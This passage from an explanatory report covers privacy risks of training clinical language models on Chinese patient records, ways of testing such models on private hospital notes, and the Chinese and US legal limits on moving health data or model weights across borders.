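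In the usual method of private training, the developer calculates how each record would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed cap. The developer then adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the cap, and uses the result to update the model. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average change. If the noise added to the total is as large as the cap, it amounts to 1% of the cap when averaged over 100 records and 0.01% when averaged over 10,000. This is one reason private training needs much larger batches and more computation, as Google Research's *VaultGemma* explains. The noise affects rare diseases most, because it can easily hide a pattern that appears in only five records.

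In tests on text, privacy protection has greatly reduced model performance. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared four private ways to train a model that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. At $\varepsilon$ of 4 and 6, the best method reached at most 63% of the performance of a model without protection. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), the coherence score of generated patient profiles fell from 3.48 to 2.04 at $\varepsilon = 3$, and some profiles contradicted themselves about the patient's health. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 74 studies of many kinds of medical AI in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, are more positive. They conclude that performance can stay clinically acceptable at moderate privacy levels, but keeping models useful and fair to all patient groups remains difficult.

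The unit of protection matters as much as $\varepsilon$. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* describes a language model with one billion parameters and a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence, or chunk of training text. It performs about as well as unprotected models from about five years earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling*. If a hospital trained a model this way and Gao's 12 documents filled 12 sequences, the guarantee for his whole file would weaken to $\varepsilon = 24$, which is too weak to be meaningful. Hospitals should ask for a guarantee per patient. Even that would not stop a model from inferring his condition from what it learned about other people.

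### Are the weights personal information?

A model's weights are its parameters, stored in a file that a developer copies to install or publish the model. No Chinese law or national standard appears to settle whether weights trained on personal information count as personal information.

The argument against treating a model's weights as personal information is that nobody can point to the numbers that relate to Gao. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took this view in 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data, although its outputs may contain some. The argument in favour is that the format of a record should not matter. The PIPL covers information in any form, and a compressed file still contains a record even though it is unreadable without the right program. On this view, if a prompt can retrieve Gao's discharge summary, the weights hold a copy of it.

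The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in December 2024, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it is insignificant. Whether a model is anonymous therefore depends on tests of that model. This fits the Chinese definition of anonymisation fairly well, because extracting a passage from a model restores the original. But, as with clinical notes, almost no model trained on patients' records would count as anonymous under a strict reading of that definition.

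If the weights contain personal information, a hospital needs the same legal ground to give them to a company as it would to share the notes. The requirements for publishing them would be stricter, because Article 25 of the PIPL forbids handlers to make personal information public without separate consent. A developer also cannot recall a published model if somebody later finds a patient's information in it. The Lingdan-V2 team has already published its models, so its legal position depends largely on how well it removed identifiers from the records.

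Outsiders cannot easily check such a model, because the tests that Li's and Ronaghi's teams ran require the training records. A regulator could ask the hospital to run these tests before the model is released and publish the results, including results for patients with rare diseases.

### Deleting a patient from a model

If the weights do contain Gao's information and he withdraws his consent, the developer has to do more than erase his notes from the dataset. Retraining without them is the only certain method, but it costs too much to repeat after every withdrawal. Machine unlearning is a cheaper method in which the developer trains the model a little further so that it stops producing his details. The developer then has to show that the model's output about him is like its output about a patient whose notes were never in the training data. Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison with matched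 patients outside the training data would be a good basis for that check.

Ordinary further training does not reliably remove text that a model has memorised. Li and colleagues compared the medical model Meditron-7B before and after fine-tuning on new tasks. When they prompted both versions with long passages from the original training text, up to 87% of the memorised passages were the same in both.

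A filter that blocks Gao's details from a model's output does not remove them from its parameters. Where deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 of the PIPL lets an organization stop processing the data instead. A hospital could argue that the filter does this for Gao's information while the model stays in use for everyone else. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would agree, and the argument would fail for any copy that runs without the filter.

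Differential privacy would make deletion less pressing. With a small $\varepsilon$ per patient, the model is already close to one trained without Gao.

### How large the risk is in practice

People who think the risk is small can point out that the worst results come from models trained on notes that include names, and few hospitals would release such models. The tests on de-identified records found little. An attacker also needs to know something about the patient already, and a billing clerk who knows Gao's visit dates can probably open his file anyway. On this view, hospitals lose useful models to prevent an attack that is harder than stealing the records.

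People who consider the privacy risk large point out that a former partner may have an appointment reminder but no access to the patient's file. Average results are also a poor guide to the risk for patients with the rarest records, who are the easiest to recognise. A test that finds no leakage shows only that one method didn't find any. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work showing that the standard membership test substantially underestimates leakage, and a published model remains exposed to better methods developed later.

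The risk that a trained model will reveal patient information looks low if the model was trained on de-identified codes from hundreds of thousands of patients and is kept inside a hospital. It is much higher for a large model that was trained repeatedly on one clinic's notes and then published.

Published studies often give too little detail to tell which case applies. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025) reviewed 464 studies that used language models on patients' data, 94 of them from China. Of the 464, 38.4% did not report whether they had taken effective measures to protect the data. There is especially little evidence on Chinese notes, because Ant Group's memorisation test used mostly text from public websites. Ronaghi and colleagues have published their code, and a hospital could adapt it to its own notes by listing the template phrases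 its doctors use.

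## Testing models on records that outsiders cannot see

If a developer offers a hospital a model that drafts discharge summaries, the doctors will want to know how often it makes mistakes. The best evidence would come from testing it on real notes that were not in its training data, because real notes contain the abbreviations, gaps and outdated diagnoses that the model will have to handle on the ward. But if the hospital keeps those notes private, nobody outside can check the reference answers, repeat the test or try a competing model on the same notes.

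Publishing the notes would solve this, but it would risk the patients' privacy and let developers train later models on the answers. If a model would get 60% of cases right without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$, and doctors at other hospitals would expect too much of it.

### Exam scores and scores on real records

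*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), suggests that exam scores don't predict how well a model handles patients, which makes closed records matter more. The team gave ten recent models 319 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about clinical guidelines, and every model got between 311 and 318 right. The same models earned only 18% to 45% of the available points when they interpreted 365 real laboratory reports from Chinese patients. Each report listed all the results, relevant or not, and the question did not say what was wrong with the patient.

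Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The models earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant findings, but about 16% of those for matching them to medical evidence or recommending what to do next. To earn the evidence points, a model had to name a source such as a Chinese guideline, although the question had asked only for an interpretation. Doctors did not take the test, so it is unclear whether they would score higher than 45%.

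In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models with general practitioners on a test built from open datasets and real outpatient records at top-grade hospitals. The models generally beat the doctors on multiple-choice questions. On written cases that required a diagnosis and treatment, they did worse than the doctors overall, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, only matched doctors with less than five years' experience. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison is out of date.

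The form of a question can affect a model's score as much as its content. In *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, the best accuracy was 90.6% when models had to recognise the right prescription, but the best F1 score was 32.7 out of 100 when they had to write one. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the first figure alone would mislead a hospital about how well models write prescriptions.

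### What a closed test leaves unchecked

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models*, tested a system that diagnoses syndromes, the patterns of symptoms that guide treatment in traditional Chinese medicine. On more than 2,000 private hospital records with 147 possible syndromes, their system identified the right one in 47.1% of cases, compared with 19.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.2% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model.

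The team cannot release the records for privacy reasons, so it offers 160 sample cases instead. These show outsiders what the records look like and let them try the prompts. They are too few to check the main result, with only about one case for each syndrome. They also appear to be a separate set, so a different score on them would not show that the published score was wrong.

Readers would need the full data to settle two doubts about the comparison. The system chooses from a fixed list of syndromes, while the other models could answer in their own words, so the scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong for using a synonym. The system also runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than DeepSeek-R1, and the team did not test Gemini without the added software. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not show which part of the system produced the gain.

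The team also states that it collected no patient data and needed no ethics review. It describes its records as de-identified, but China's 2023 ethics measures can exempt research on anonymised data, not research on de-identified data. If the records were not legally anonymous, an ethics committee should have reviewed the study.

A developer can also inflate a score by accident when dividing the records. *LingLan* (2026), a paper on another model for traditional medicine, reports that the team reserved 20% of its own medical records for testing, a common method. This works if the developer reserves 20% of the patients. But if the developer reserves 20% of the notes at random, and Gao Feng has 12 notes, the chance that all 12 land in the same set, training or test, is $0.8^{12} + 0.2^{12}$, or about 7%. In the other 93% of cases, the model trains on some of his notes and is tested on the rest.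 Outsiders could discover this only from a list showing which notes belong to which patient.

### Sixty published cases

The most open Chinese comparison of models with doctors covers traditional medicine. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 outpatient cases chosen from 349 collected from 62 hospitals. Sixteen models answered all 60 cases, and 60 doctors from 47 hospitals answered six each, so each case had six doctors' answers. Five senior specialists, who did not know which answers came from models, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including diagnosis, choice of herbs, dosage and advice.

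The best models scored higher than the doctors. DeepSeek-R1 outscored them by an average of 0.67 points and beat their average in 58 of the 60 cases. Three of the four specialised traditional-medicine models scored far lower than the doctors. One of them, BianCang, gave the same lung diagnosis in 42 of its 60 answers, including for a patient with kidney disease.

The models scored highly but did not prescribe as doctors do. Most of the leading models used more herbs and larger total doses than the doctors, and some prescriptions included pangolin scales, which come from a protected animal. Several models added diagnoses that the patient's file did not support. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because Xie and colleagues describe habits that could identify a model, such as explanations in brackets and phrases in English.

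Other researchers can follow up these doubts because the team published the 60 cases, its prompts and its code. Another group of specialists could grade new answers to the same cases and be told to penalise unsafe prescriptions. Outsiders can also spot problems in the paper, which says in one place that 42 doctors contributed the 60 cases and in another that 12 did. The number matters because cases from one doctor tend to resemble each other.

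Publication was possible because every patient had given written consent and an ethics committee had approved the study. Getting consent is manageable for 349 patients but much harder for an archive of 160,000. The cases had not appeared in print before, so the models tested in 2025 had probably not trained on them. Later models may have, so their scores on these 60 cases will mean less each year.

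In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) released a larger set of 1,275 Chinese inpatient records, in which a model must revise its decisions as the patient's condition changes. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, averaged 43.4% on the Chinese cases, compared with 85.0% for humans. The team's description of how it chose the records shows that it removed 927 records of patients who had died, so a hospital cannot use the benchmark to find out whether a model recognises a patient who is dying.

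The release also creates a privacy risk. The team used fixed text patterns to find personal information such as names and telephone numbers. In Burkin's test on English nursing notes, pattern rules alone found only about a quarter of the identifiers. The Chinese records may have contained fewer identifiers to begin with, but the hospital cannot recall the records if someone recognises a patient.

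### How precise a small test can be

Even a perfectly fair test on 60 cases gives only a rough answer, because another 60 patients would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases right, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% correct on 60 cases, the square root is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/60} \approx 0.052$, and the interval is 80% plus or minus about 10 points. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be 70% or 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases:

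| Cases | 95% interval for a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 60 | 70% to 90% |
| 240 | 75% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 2,000 | 78% to 82% |

This formula does not apply directly to Xie and colleagues' results because they are average ratings, but the same caution applies. Sixty cases are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 outscored the doctors, since it scored higher in 58 of them, but too few to rank it against Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, which scored almost as high. The team's statistical test found no significant difference among the top models.

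Outsiders also cannot see the real inpatient notes used in a study led by Peking Union Medical College Hospital. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the admission notes of patients from ten hospitals and asked for a diagnosis. The two best models, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o, were each right for 30 of 47 patients, or 64% (95% confidence interval about 50% to 78%).

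The interval accounts only for chance in which notes were sampled, not for how the researchers chose and prepared them. Yang and colleagues excluded cases that depended on raw images or on laboratory results not yet available at admission, then dropped three of the remaining 50 notes because their information was ambiguous. Doctors on a ward cannot exclude such patients. The team also translated the notes into English before testing the models, so the result gives little evidence of how well they read Chinese.

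Counting notes instead of patients makes a test look more precise than it is. If a test has $m$ notes per patient and the results for one patient's notes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ notes are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 notes from 100 patients and $\rho = 0.5$, that is $1000/5.5$, or about 180. The margin for a score of 80% is then about 6 points instead of 2.5.

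Comparing two models requires the results for each case. Suppose model A is right on 48 of 60 cases and model B on 51. If they disagree on nine cases, with B right on six and A on three, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Readers can't work this out if a hospital publishes only the overall scores, 80% and 85%.

### Hosted tests with hidden answers

MedBench, a testing platform led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lets developers test models without seeing the answers. *MedBench* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced the platform with 300,901 questions. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the current version has more than 700,000 tasks, which clinicians from over 500 institutions helped to check.

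A developer can register an online connection to its model, and the platform sends the questions to the model. Alternatively, the developer can download a random set of questions, run the model on its own computers and upload the answers. Either way, the reference answers stay on the platform's server, which returns only the scores. The platform changes the set of questions about every three months and limits how often developers can submit.

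MedBench also makes guessing harder. It shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions and gives a model credit only if it answers every version correctly. With five options in five different orders, a model that guesses at random has a $(1/5)^5$ chance of getting credit, or about 1 in 3,000.

Hiding the answers makes cheating harder and lets people compare models fairly, but it does not protect patients' privacy. The developer receives the questions in both modes, and some come from real case histories, so privacy depends on how the hospitals and MedBench's staff prepared the cases beforehand. For the 2024 version, doctors rewrote the case histories to remove personal information and to prevent models from recalling the original text. Rewriting makes cases safer to share but also tidier than ward notes.

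Developers can still prepare for the test. The 2024 version drew 8,913 questions for each round. At five minutes a question, five doctors could answer them all in about four weeks, and the developer could train its model on their answers in case the same questions came up again.

Outsiders cannot check the answer key either. If a reference answer is wrong or out of date, every model that answers correctly loses points, and its developer sees only a lower score. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, marks the answers to open questions. Ding and colleagues report that its marks agree closely with doctors' on key tasks, but it is closely related to one of the models they tested, and a language model may favour answers written in its own style.

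The published runs also limited each model to 2,048 tokens of input. At 500 tokens a note, that is about four notes, too few for Gao Feng's 12 documents. Ding and colleagues add that the data come mainly from large tertiary hospitals and academic centres, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model would work well in a county hospital.

### Sending the model to the hospital

A developer could instead give the hospital a copy of the model, and hospital staff would run it on their own notes and report only the scores. This protects patients better than any other test on real notes, and the hospital can use complete records in their original wording. If ten hospitals ran the same model with the same instructions and scoring, readers would learn how much its accuracy varies among them.

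Hospitals can easily test open models on their own computers, without sending records outside. DeepSeek, an open model, was running in more than 820 Chinese hospitals by May 2025, according to Yang and colleagues. Companies that keep their models closed, such as OpenAI, are unlikely to hand over a copy, so testing one usually means sending the records to the company. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which researchers removed names and diagnoses from Chinese admission records, then submitted the records to seven models through the online services of six companies, some of them American. Yang's team also used online services, even for DeepSeek, which it could have run inside a hospital. Secure hardware could in principle protect both the records and the model, if the company agreed to use it.

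Outsiders still have to trust the hospital's scores. A hospital that helped build the model, or earns money from licensing its records, has a reason to choose easy cases or leave out bad results. The hospital could reduce doubts about its scores by publishing its rules for choosing and scoring cases before it runs the test.

### Access under a signed agreement

By contrast, researchers anywhere can apply to download the American MIMIC collections, which contain de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. An applicant must complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to try to identify patients or pass the records on. Users who publish results must also share their code. Hundreds of teams can therefore check each other's work on the same patients.

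Chinese researchers use MIMIC too. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned the records of 437 MIMIC-III patients into simulated patients, whom a model had to question before making a diagnosis. Models scored above 4 out of 5 for how they asked questions, but between 2.1 and 3.0 for how much of the relevant information they covered. Other teams can check these results against the original records. But the records are in English and describe American intensive care patients, so the scores do not show how a model would perform on Gao Feng's notes.

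The agreement protects patients only if users follow it. Once thousands of people have copies, someone may paste notes into an online chatbot or leave them on an open server. Every user can also see the test answers, and developers have trained models on MIMIC, including Llemr, the medical model from the membership tests. A developer who tests on MIMIC needs to show that the model was not trained on the same patients' records.

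A Chinese hospital could not simply copy this arrangement, because it would normally need each patient's separate consent before giving de-identified records to another research team. Foreign teams would also face export rules. Xie's team offers a small version of the arrangement, in which it may share the 289 unpublished cases on reasonable request with researchers who sign a data-use agreement. Its patients had consented. The team decides which requests are reasonable, so it could refuse a critic, whereas MIMIC applies the same conditions to everyone.

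### Synthetic records

A hospital could also publish invented records that resemble its real ones. Software usually generates them, either after being trained on real notes or by following rules based on the hospital's statistics. Anyone could download the records, check the labels and compare models.

Synthetic records can still reveal private information, because a generator trained on real notes can repeat parts of them. Differential privacy limits this but lowers the quality of the records, as with the self-contradictory patient profiles described earlier.

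The greater difficulty is that a score on synthetic notes shows only how well a model handles synthetic patients. Generators tend to reproduce common patterns and lose rare ones, but doctors most need to know how the model handles unusual cases. A hospital could measure the difference by running several models on both its real notes and the synthetic ones, then publishing both sets of scores. If the models ranked in the same order with similar scores, outsiders could use the synthetic notes to compare new models. Otherwise, the synthetic notes would still be useful for finding software faults.

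The options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Protection for patients | What outsiders can check | Risk that models train on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every case | Weak, unless patients consent and identifiers are gone | Labels, scores and new models | High |
| Publishing a small sample | Good for most patients | The format and a few labels | Low for the rest |
| Hosted test with hidden answers | Depends on how well staff edit the cases | Scores of many models, but not the labels | Low to moderate |
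| Sending the model to the hospital | Strong | Only what the hospital reports | Low |
| Signed agreement | Moderate | Labels, scores and new models, for approved users | Moderate to high |
| Synthetic records | Good if the generator does not copy | Everything except how well the records match real ones | High |

A hospital could publish 60 cases from patients who consent, keep 2,000 private for testing models brought to the hospital, and report scores on both. If a model scored much higher on the published cases, that would suggest it had trained on those cases.

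### What regulators ask for

The strictest requirements apply to software that counts as a medical device. The National Medical Products Administration's review guidance on deep-learning software requires quality control when companies choose, train and evaluate an algorithm, according to the Fangda lawyers Zhang and colleagues. If a product keeps learning after approval, the company must verify that each update is safe and effective and, where required, apply to change the registration. It can then deploy the update only after the agency approves it.

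Under the agency's 2022 registration guidelines, the training, tuning and test sets must not overlap, and the mix of cases in the test set should match real practice. Companies may also use an outside test database, whose managers must keep it closed to developers. The agency can ask for details that a hospital would not publish, but doctors at other hospitals do not see the full registration file.

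Many language models do not go through this review. Under the agency's 2021 classification rules, software does not count as a medical device if it works on patients' complaints or the written conclusions of test reports rather than data from a device. A program that reads Gao Feng's chest X-ray would need registration, but one that summarises his ward notes probably would not, even though a summary that omits his drug allergy could harm him.

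The October 2025 opinions on AI in health care call for evaluation of large models, which could cover some of these tools, but the opinions are policy guidance and set no pass mark. MedBench is an obvious candidate for this evaluation because a national pilot base for AI in health care hosts it, and Ding and colleagues suggest that hospitals and regulators use its scores to judge whether a model is ready. Its scores cannot replace a test on a hospital's own notes, for the reasons above. Zhang and colleagues found no technical standard specific to healthcare AI systems as of 2025, so two hospitals that each report a "clinical evaluation" may have done very different things.

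### Who can audit a result

Few people outside a project can check a model's test results on private hospital notes. The device regulator can do so for registered products. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, inspectors can ask about training data, but only for services offered to the public. The hospital's ethics committee mainly checks the risk to patients and may have no member who can judge a test design. Journal reviewers normally see the paper but not the records.

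A hospital could let an outside doctor and a statistician audit the test on its premises. If they worked on the hospital's behalf under a written agreement, Article 21 of the PIPL would probably apply, and the hospital would not need the separate consent required for sharing records with another handler. It would still need a legal ground for using the records in the test.

Besides the final score, the auditors would need the rules for choosing cases and the number of patients excluded at each step, with reasons, to judge whether the cases were typical. They would need the research numbers of the patients in the training and test sets, and the dates of the notes, to rule out overlap between the two sets. To repeat the scoring, they would need the exact version of the model, the prompt, every answer and the instructions for the people or software that marked them.

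They would also have to read some of the original notes. Suppose they read 100 at random and find that the reference diagnosis is wrong in six. The error rate in the whole set is then probably between 1% and 11%, and at 6% even a perfect model would score about 94%. Two doctors, each spending ten minutes per note, could check all 100 in about two days.

The auditors could then publish the number of cases, the exclusions, the error rate in the labels, and the model's score with its confidence interval for each age group and type of hospital. None of this would reveal any patient's details. They should also say who paid them, and whether the hospital or the developer could have stopped them from publishing a bad result.

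## Sending records or models across the border

If a foreign university wants to test a model on Chinese ward notes, either the notes have to leave China or the model has to enter it. China restricts the export of the notes. Since 2025 the United States has also restricted Chinese researchers' access to American databases.

### What counts as an export

Emailing a patient's discharge summary to a colleague in Amsterdam is an export, and so is giving that colleague remote access to it. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's filing guide for standard contracts, a hospital exports personal information if it keeps the records in China but people or organisations abroad can query, retrieve or download them. Because the definition depends on whether they have access, even a foreign partner's unused login would seem to count.

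A doctor who pastes a note into a chatbot that runs on a foreign server also exports the note, even if the doctor only wants a translation. A separate clause in the guide covers foreign organisations that directly process the data of people in China, which could include a foreign health app with Chinese users.

The guide is less clear about a foreign researcher who reads the notes on a screen inside the Shanghai hospital. It refers to people and organisations abroad, so reading them there is probably not an export until the researcher takes notes home or logs in from abroad. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, lists on-site use among the arrangements that successful collaborations rely on.

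It is also unclear whether sending a trained model abroad counts as exporting personal information, because no Chinese rule settles whether a model's weights contain any. A cautious hospital would treat the transfer as an export unless its own tests failed to extract any patient's text from the weights.

### Three routes and their thresholds

Under the PIPL, a hospital has three main routes for exporting records. For a security assessment, the hospital applies through its provincial cyberspace office, and the national administration reviews the data, the recipient's safeguards and the risks after export. With a standard contract, the hospital signs the administration's template with the recipient, assesses the impact on patients, and files the contract and the assessment with the provincial office. For certification, an approved body checks the hospital's arrangements under rules in force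 since January 2026.

The current thresholds come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). For hospital records they work out as follows:

| What the hospital exports, counted from 1 January each year | Route |
|---|---|
| Health information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Health information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
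| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the hospital operates critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |
| Academic data with no personal information or important data | None |

Organizations can send ordinary personal information about up to 100,000 people a year abroad without using an official transfer route. This exemption excludes sensitive information, so sending even one patient's record requires a route. Other exemptions cover emergencies that threaten someone's life and contracts with the person concerned, which might include a patient arranging treatment abroad, but neither would cover a model test.

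At least under Beijing's free-trade-zone rules, officials count people rather than documents, so Gao's 12 documents would count as one person. The filing guide forbids hospitals from splitting a large export into smaller ones to stay under the threshold. The infertility team in Chengdu that translated 8,201 patients' notes with ChatGPT-4o would have been under the 10,000-person threshold. The team would still have needed a contract or certification if the notes remained personal information and reached a server abroad.

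Large hospitals may also count as critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure or leakage could seriously harm the country. Zhong Lun's *Data Collection and Processing*, a guide to health data rules, cites a 2016 inspection manual that supports this. A hospital with this status needs a security assessment to export even one patient's record for research.

A hospital using any of these routes still needs the patient's consent. Under Article 39 of the PIPL, it has to tell each patient who the foreign recipient is, what the recipient will do with the information and how to exercise their rights against it, and then obtain separate consent. In a 2024 case about exports of non-health data, a Chinese court held that consent bundled into a long privacy policy did not count as separate consent, according to Thibaut.

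### When health data become "important data"

"Important data" are data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused them. According to Thibaut, health data are more likely to qualify if they cover millions of patients, link hospitals, are connected to disease surveillance or are used to train AI. Regulators have deliberately kept the category vague, which lets them judge each case.

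Under the 2024 provisions, a hospital need not apply for an assessment on the ground that its data are important unless an authority has notified it that they are, or has published a list that includes them. According to Zhong Lun's guide, the health authorities had published no such list for medicine.

Beijing's 2025 negative list for its free-trade zone gives the most specific official indication of which health records count as important data. It includes record databases covering 100,000 people or more, and detailed data on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases about any number of people. The list applies to drug, device and AI companies, not hospitals, so a hospital can use it only as a guide.

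The same list gives AI companies more room than hospitals have. For model training or testing, a company in the zone can export text containing sensitive information on up to 100,000 people under a contract or certification, whereas a hospital needs a security assessment for 10,000 or more. The list also classes some valuable development material as important data, including source code, test data and "base model data", which could cover a model's weights.

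Older health rules also restrict exports. Measures from 2014 forbid storing population health information, which includes medical records, on overseas servers, and Zhong Lun reads them as a ban on export. Measures from 2018 require a security assessment before health data is exported, even for small transfers. The 2024 provisions override two earlier sets of cyberspace rules but do not mention these health rules. A hospital could therefore file a valid standard contract for 5,000 patients and still breach the health ministry's measures.

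In practice, officials do not treat the 2014 measures as an absolute ban. Beijing Friendship Hospital got approval to send clinical trial data to medical research centres at the University of Amsterdam. Thibaut cautions that the National Health Commission sponsored the transfer as a showcase project, so it is weak evidence of how a county hospital's application would fare.

### Human genetic resources

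China regulates human genetic resources separately. These are tissue, cells and other material containing human genes, and the gene and genome data that laboratories produce from it. Since 2023 the rules have excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data, so most of Gao's file falls outside them.

A clinical dataset comes under the rules when it contains genetic information. For example, a lung cancer patient's discharge summary may report a mutation in the EGFR gene, which a laboratory found in the patient's tissue and doctors use to choose a drug. The National Health Commission's guide to licences for international research covers genes, genomes and nucleic acid markers such as tumour DNA in the blood, and linked information on disease and ethnicity. The licence does not apply to international cooperation for diagnosis and treatment, but reusing the EGFR result to test a model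 is research.

The rules on genetic resources can apply even if nothing leaves China. Foreign organisations and the companies they control in China may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources there or send them abroad, and they can use them in research only with a Chinese partner. Before giving a foreign party access to genetic information, the Chinese partner must report to the National Health Commission, submit a backup copy and obtain a registration number. Joint research usually also needs approval, and projects that sequence the genomes of more than 500 people can face a security review. Approval under the genetic rules does not count as approval under the cyberspace rules, or the other way round.

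In May 2026 the commission published draft rules that *Strategic Compliance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes as major regulatory relief. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain the main changes. A company would count as foreign only if foreigners held at least 50% of it, whereas the current test also includes other forms of control. Large population studies would need approval to collect samples from at least 10,000 people, up from 3,000. Researchers publishing a paper could meet the reporting duty by submitting their data to a national centre, without the current wait of a week or two. The rules were apparently still a draft in early December 2026.

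### A foreign model and 5,000 records

Suppose Gao's hospital and a foreign university want to test how well a foreign model summarises ward notes. The university asks for de-identified records of 5,000 patients.

The records are still sensitive personal information, since only anonymised data fall outside the PIPL. The hospital needs its ethics committee's approval, a legal ground for the research, and each patient's separate consent to sharing the record and to exporting it. At five minutes per patient, asking for consent would take one full-time employee about ten weeks.

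A hospital can normally use a standard contract or certification if it exports data on fewer than 10,000 patients in a year, counting all its exports together. For example, a hospital may want to export data on 5,000 patients after its cancer department has sent data on 6,000 to a drug company that year. If no patient is in both groups, the total is 11,000 and the hospital needs a security assessment. If 1,500 patients are in both, the total is 9,500 and a contract or certification is enough.

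The hospital should then check whether any authority has classed its data as important, and would be wise to leave out detailed HIV records. It should also search the notes for gene results and either remove them or follow the rules on genetic data. Because of the 2014 and 2018 measures, it should consult the health authorities before signing. If the university plans to send the notes to an AI company's online service, the consent forms and the contract must cover that company too.

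The university may not need 5,000 records. Testing on 5,000 cases instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin of error for a score of 80% only from 2.5 points to about 1.1. Unless the university wants separate results for small groups of patients, 1,000 would fit the PIPL's necessity test better.

If the university sends the model to the hospital instead, most of these steps disappear:

| Requirement | Records go to the university | Model runs inside the hospital |
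|---|---|---|
| Legal ground and ethics review | Yes | Yes |
| Consent to foreign sharing and export | Yes, from every patient | No |
| Export route | Contract or certification, or an assessment if the yearly total reaches 10,000 | None, if only overall scores leave |
| Genetic rules | Apply if the notes contain gene results | Apply if foreign staff can read those results |
| What the university receives | Notes, answers and scores | Scores |

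The hospital could argue that it has a legal ground for the test because checking a tool before its doctors use it is part of providing care. This argument is more convincing if the hospital really plans to adopt the tool.

The arrangement works only if patient data do not leave by another route. The model's software might send logs or error reports to its maker, so hospital staff should run it without an internet connection. The university will also want to see the notes that the model summarised badly, because a score of 80% does not show what went wrong in the other 20%. Sending those notes would be an export, but the hospital's doctors could instead sort the errors into types, such as a missed allergy or a wrong date, and write invented examples of each. If the university wanted to train the model on the hospital's notes and take it abroad, the unsettled question about weights would apply.

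### American limits on access from China

Chinese researchers also face restrictions on using foreign data. On 4 April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, barred institutions in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, from its controlled-access data repositories, which researchers can use only after approval, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). The ban also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the repositories cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and other subjects, and that an NIH spokesperson said the agency was also ending projects already under way.

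The ban follows a Justice Department rule, also from 2025, on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The rule prohibits or restricts deals that would give Chinese organisations access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans within a year, or genome data on more than 100. It covers even anonymised data, whereas Chinese law lets anonymised patient data leave freely unless they count as important data. It also targets only six countries, while China's export routes apply to recipients anywhere.

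NIH has since gone beyond the Justice Department's requirements. In September 2025 it restricted the sharing of biological samples with the listed countries and set new security standards for its repositories, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025). In December 2025 it proposed a single policy for all controlled-access data (Federal Register, 2025). Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH appears not to have issued a final version by early December. The access ban and the Justice Department rule still appear to be in force.

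### Arguments for and against the controls

Supporters of China's controls first cite security. The State Council described health data as a strategic resource in 2016, and the Ministry of State Security has warned that foreign bodies use scientific cooperation as cover for taking sensitive data, according to Thibaut. The security argument is strongest for genome databases, because genes do not change and they reveal information about relatives and whole populations. It is weak for 5,000 summaries of pneumonia admissions, which would tell a foreign government very little.

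Chinese officials also say that, as a matter of sovereignty, the state should control data created within its borders. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, argue that Beijing applies this principle unevenly, keeping genetic data at home while attracting data from abroad. Chinese officials can reply that the United States, through its ban, now also keeps its data from a rival.

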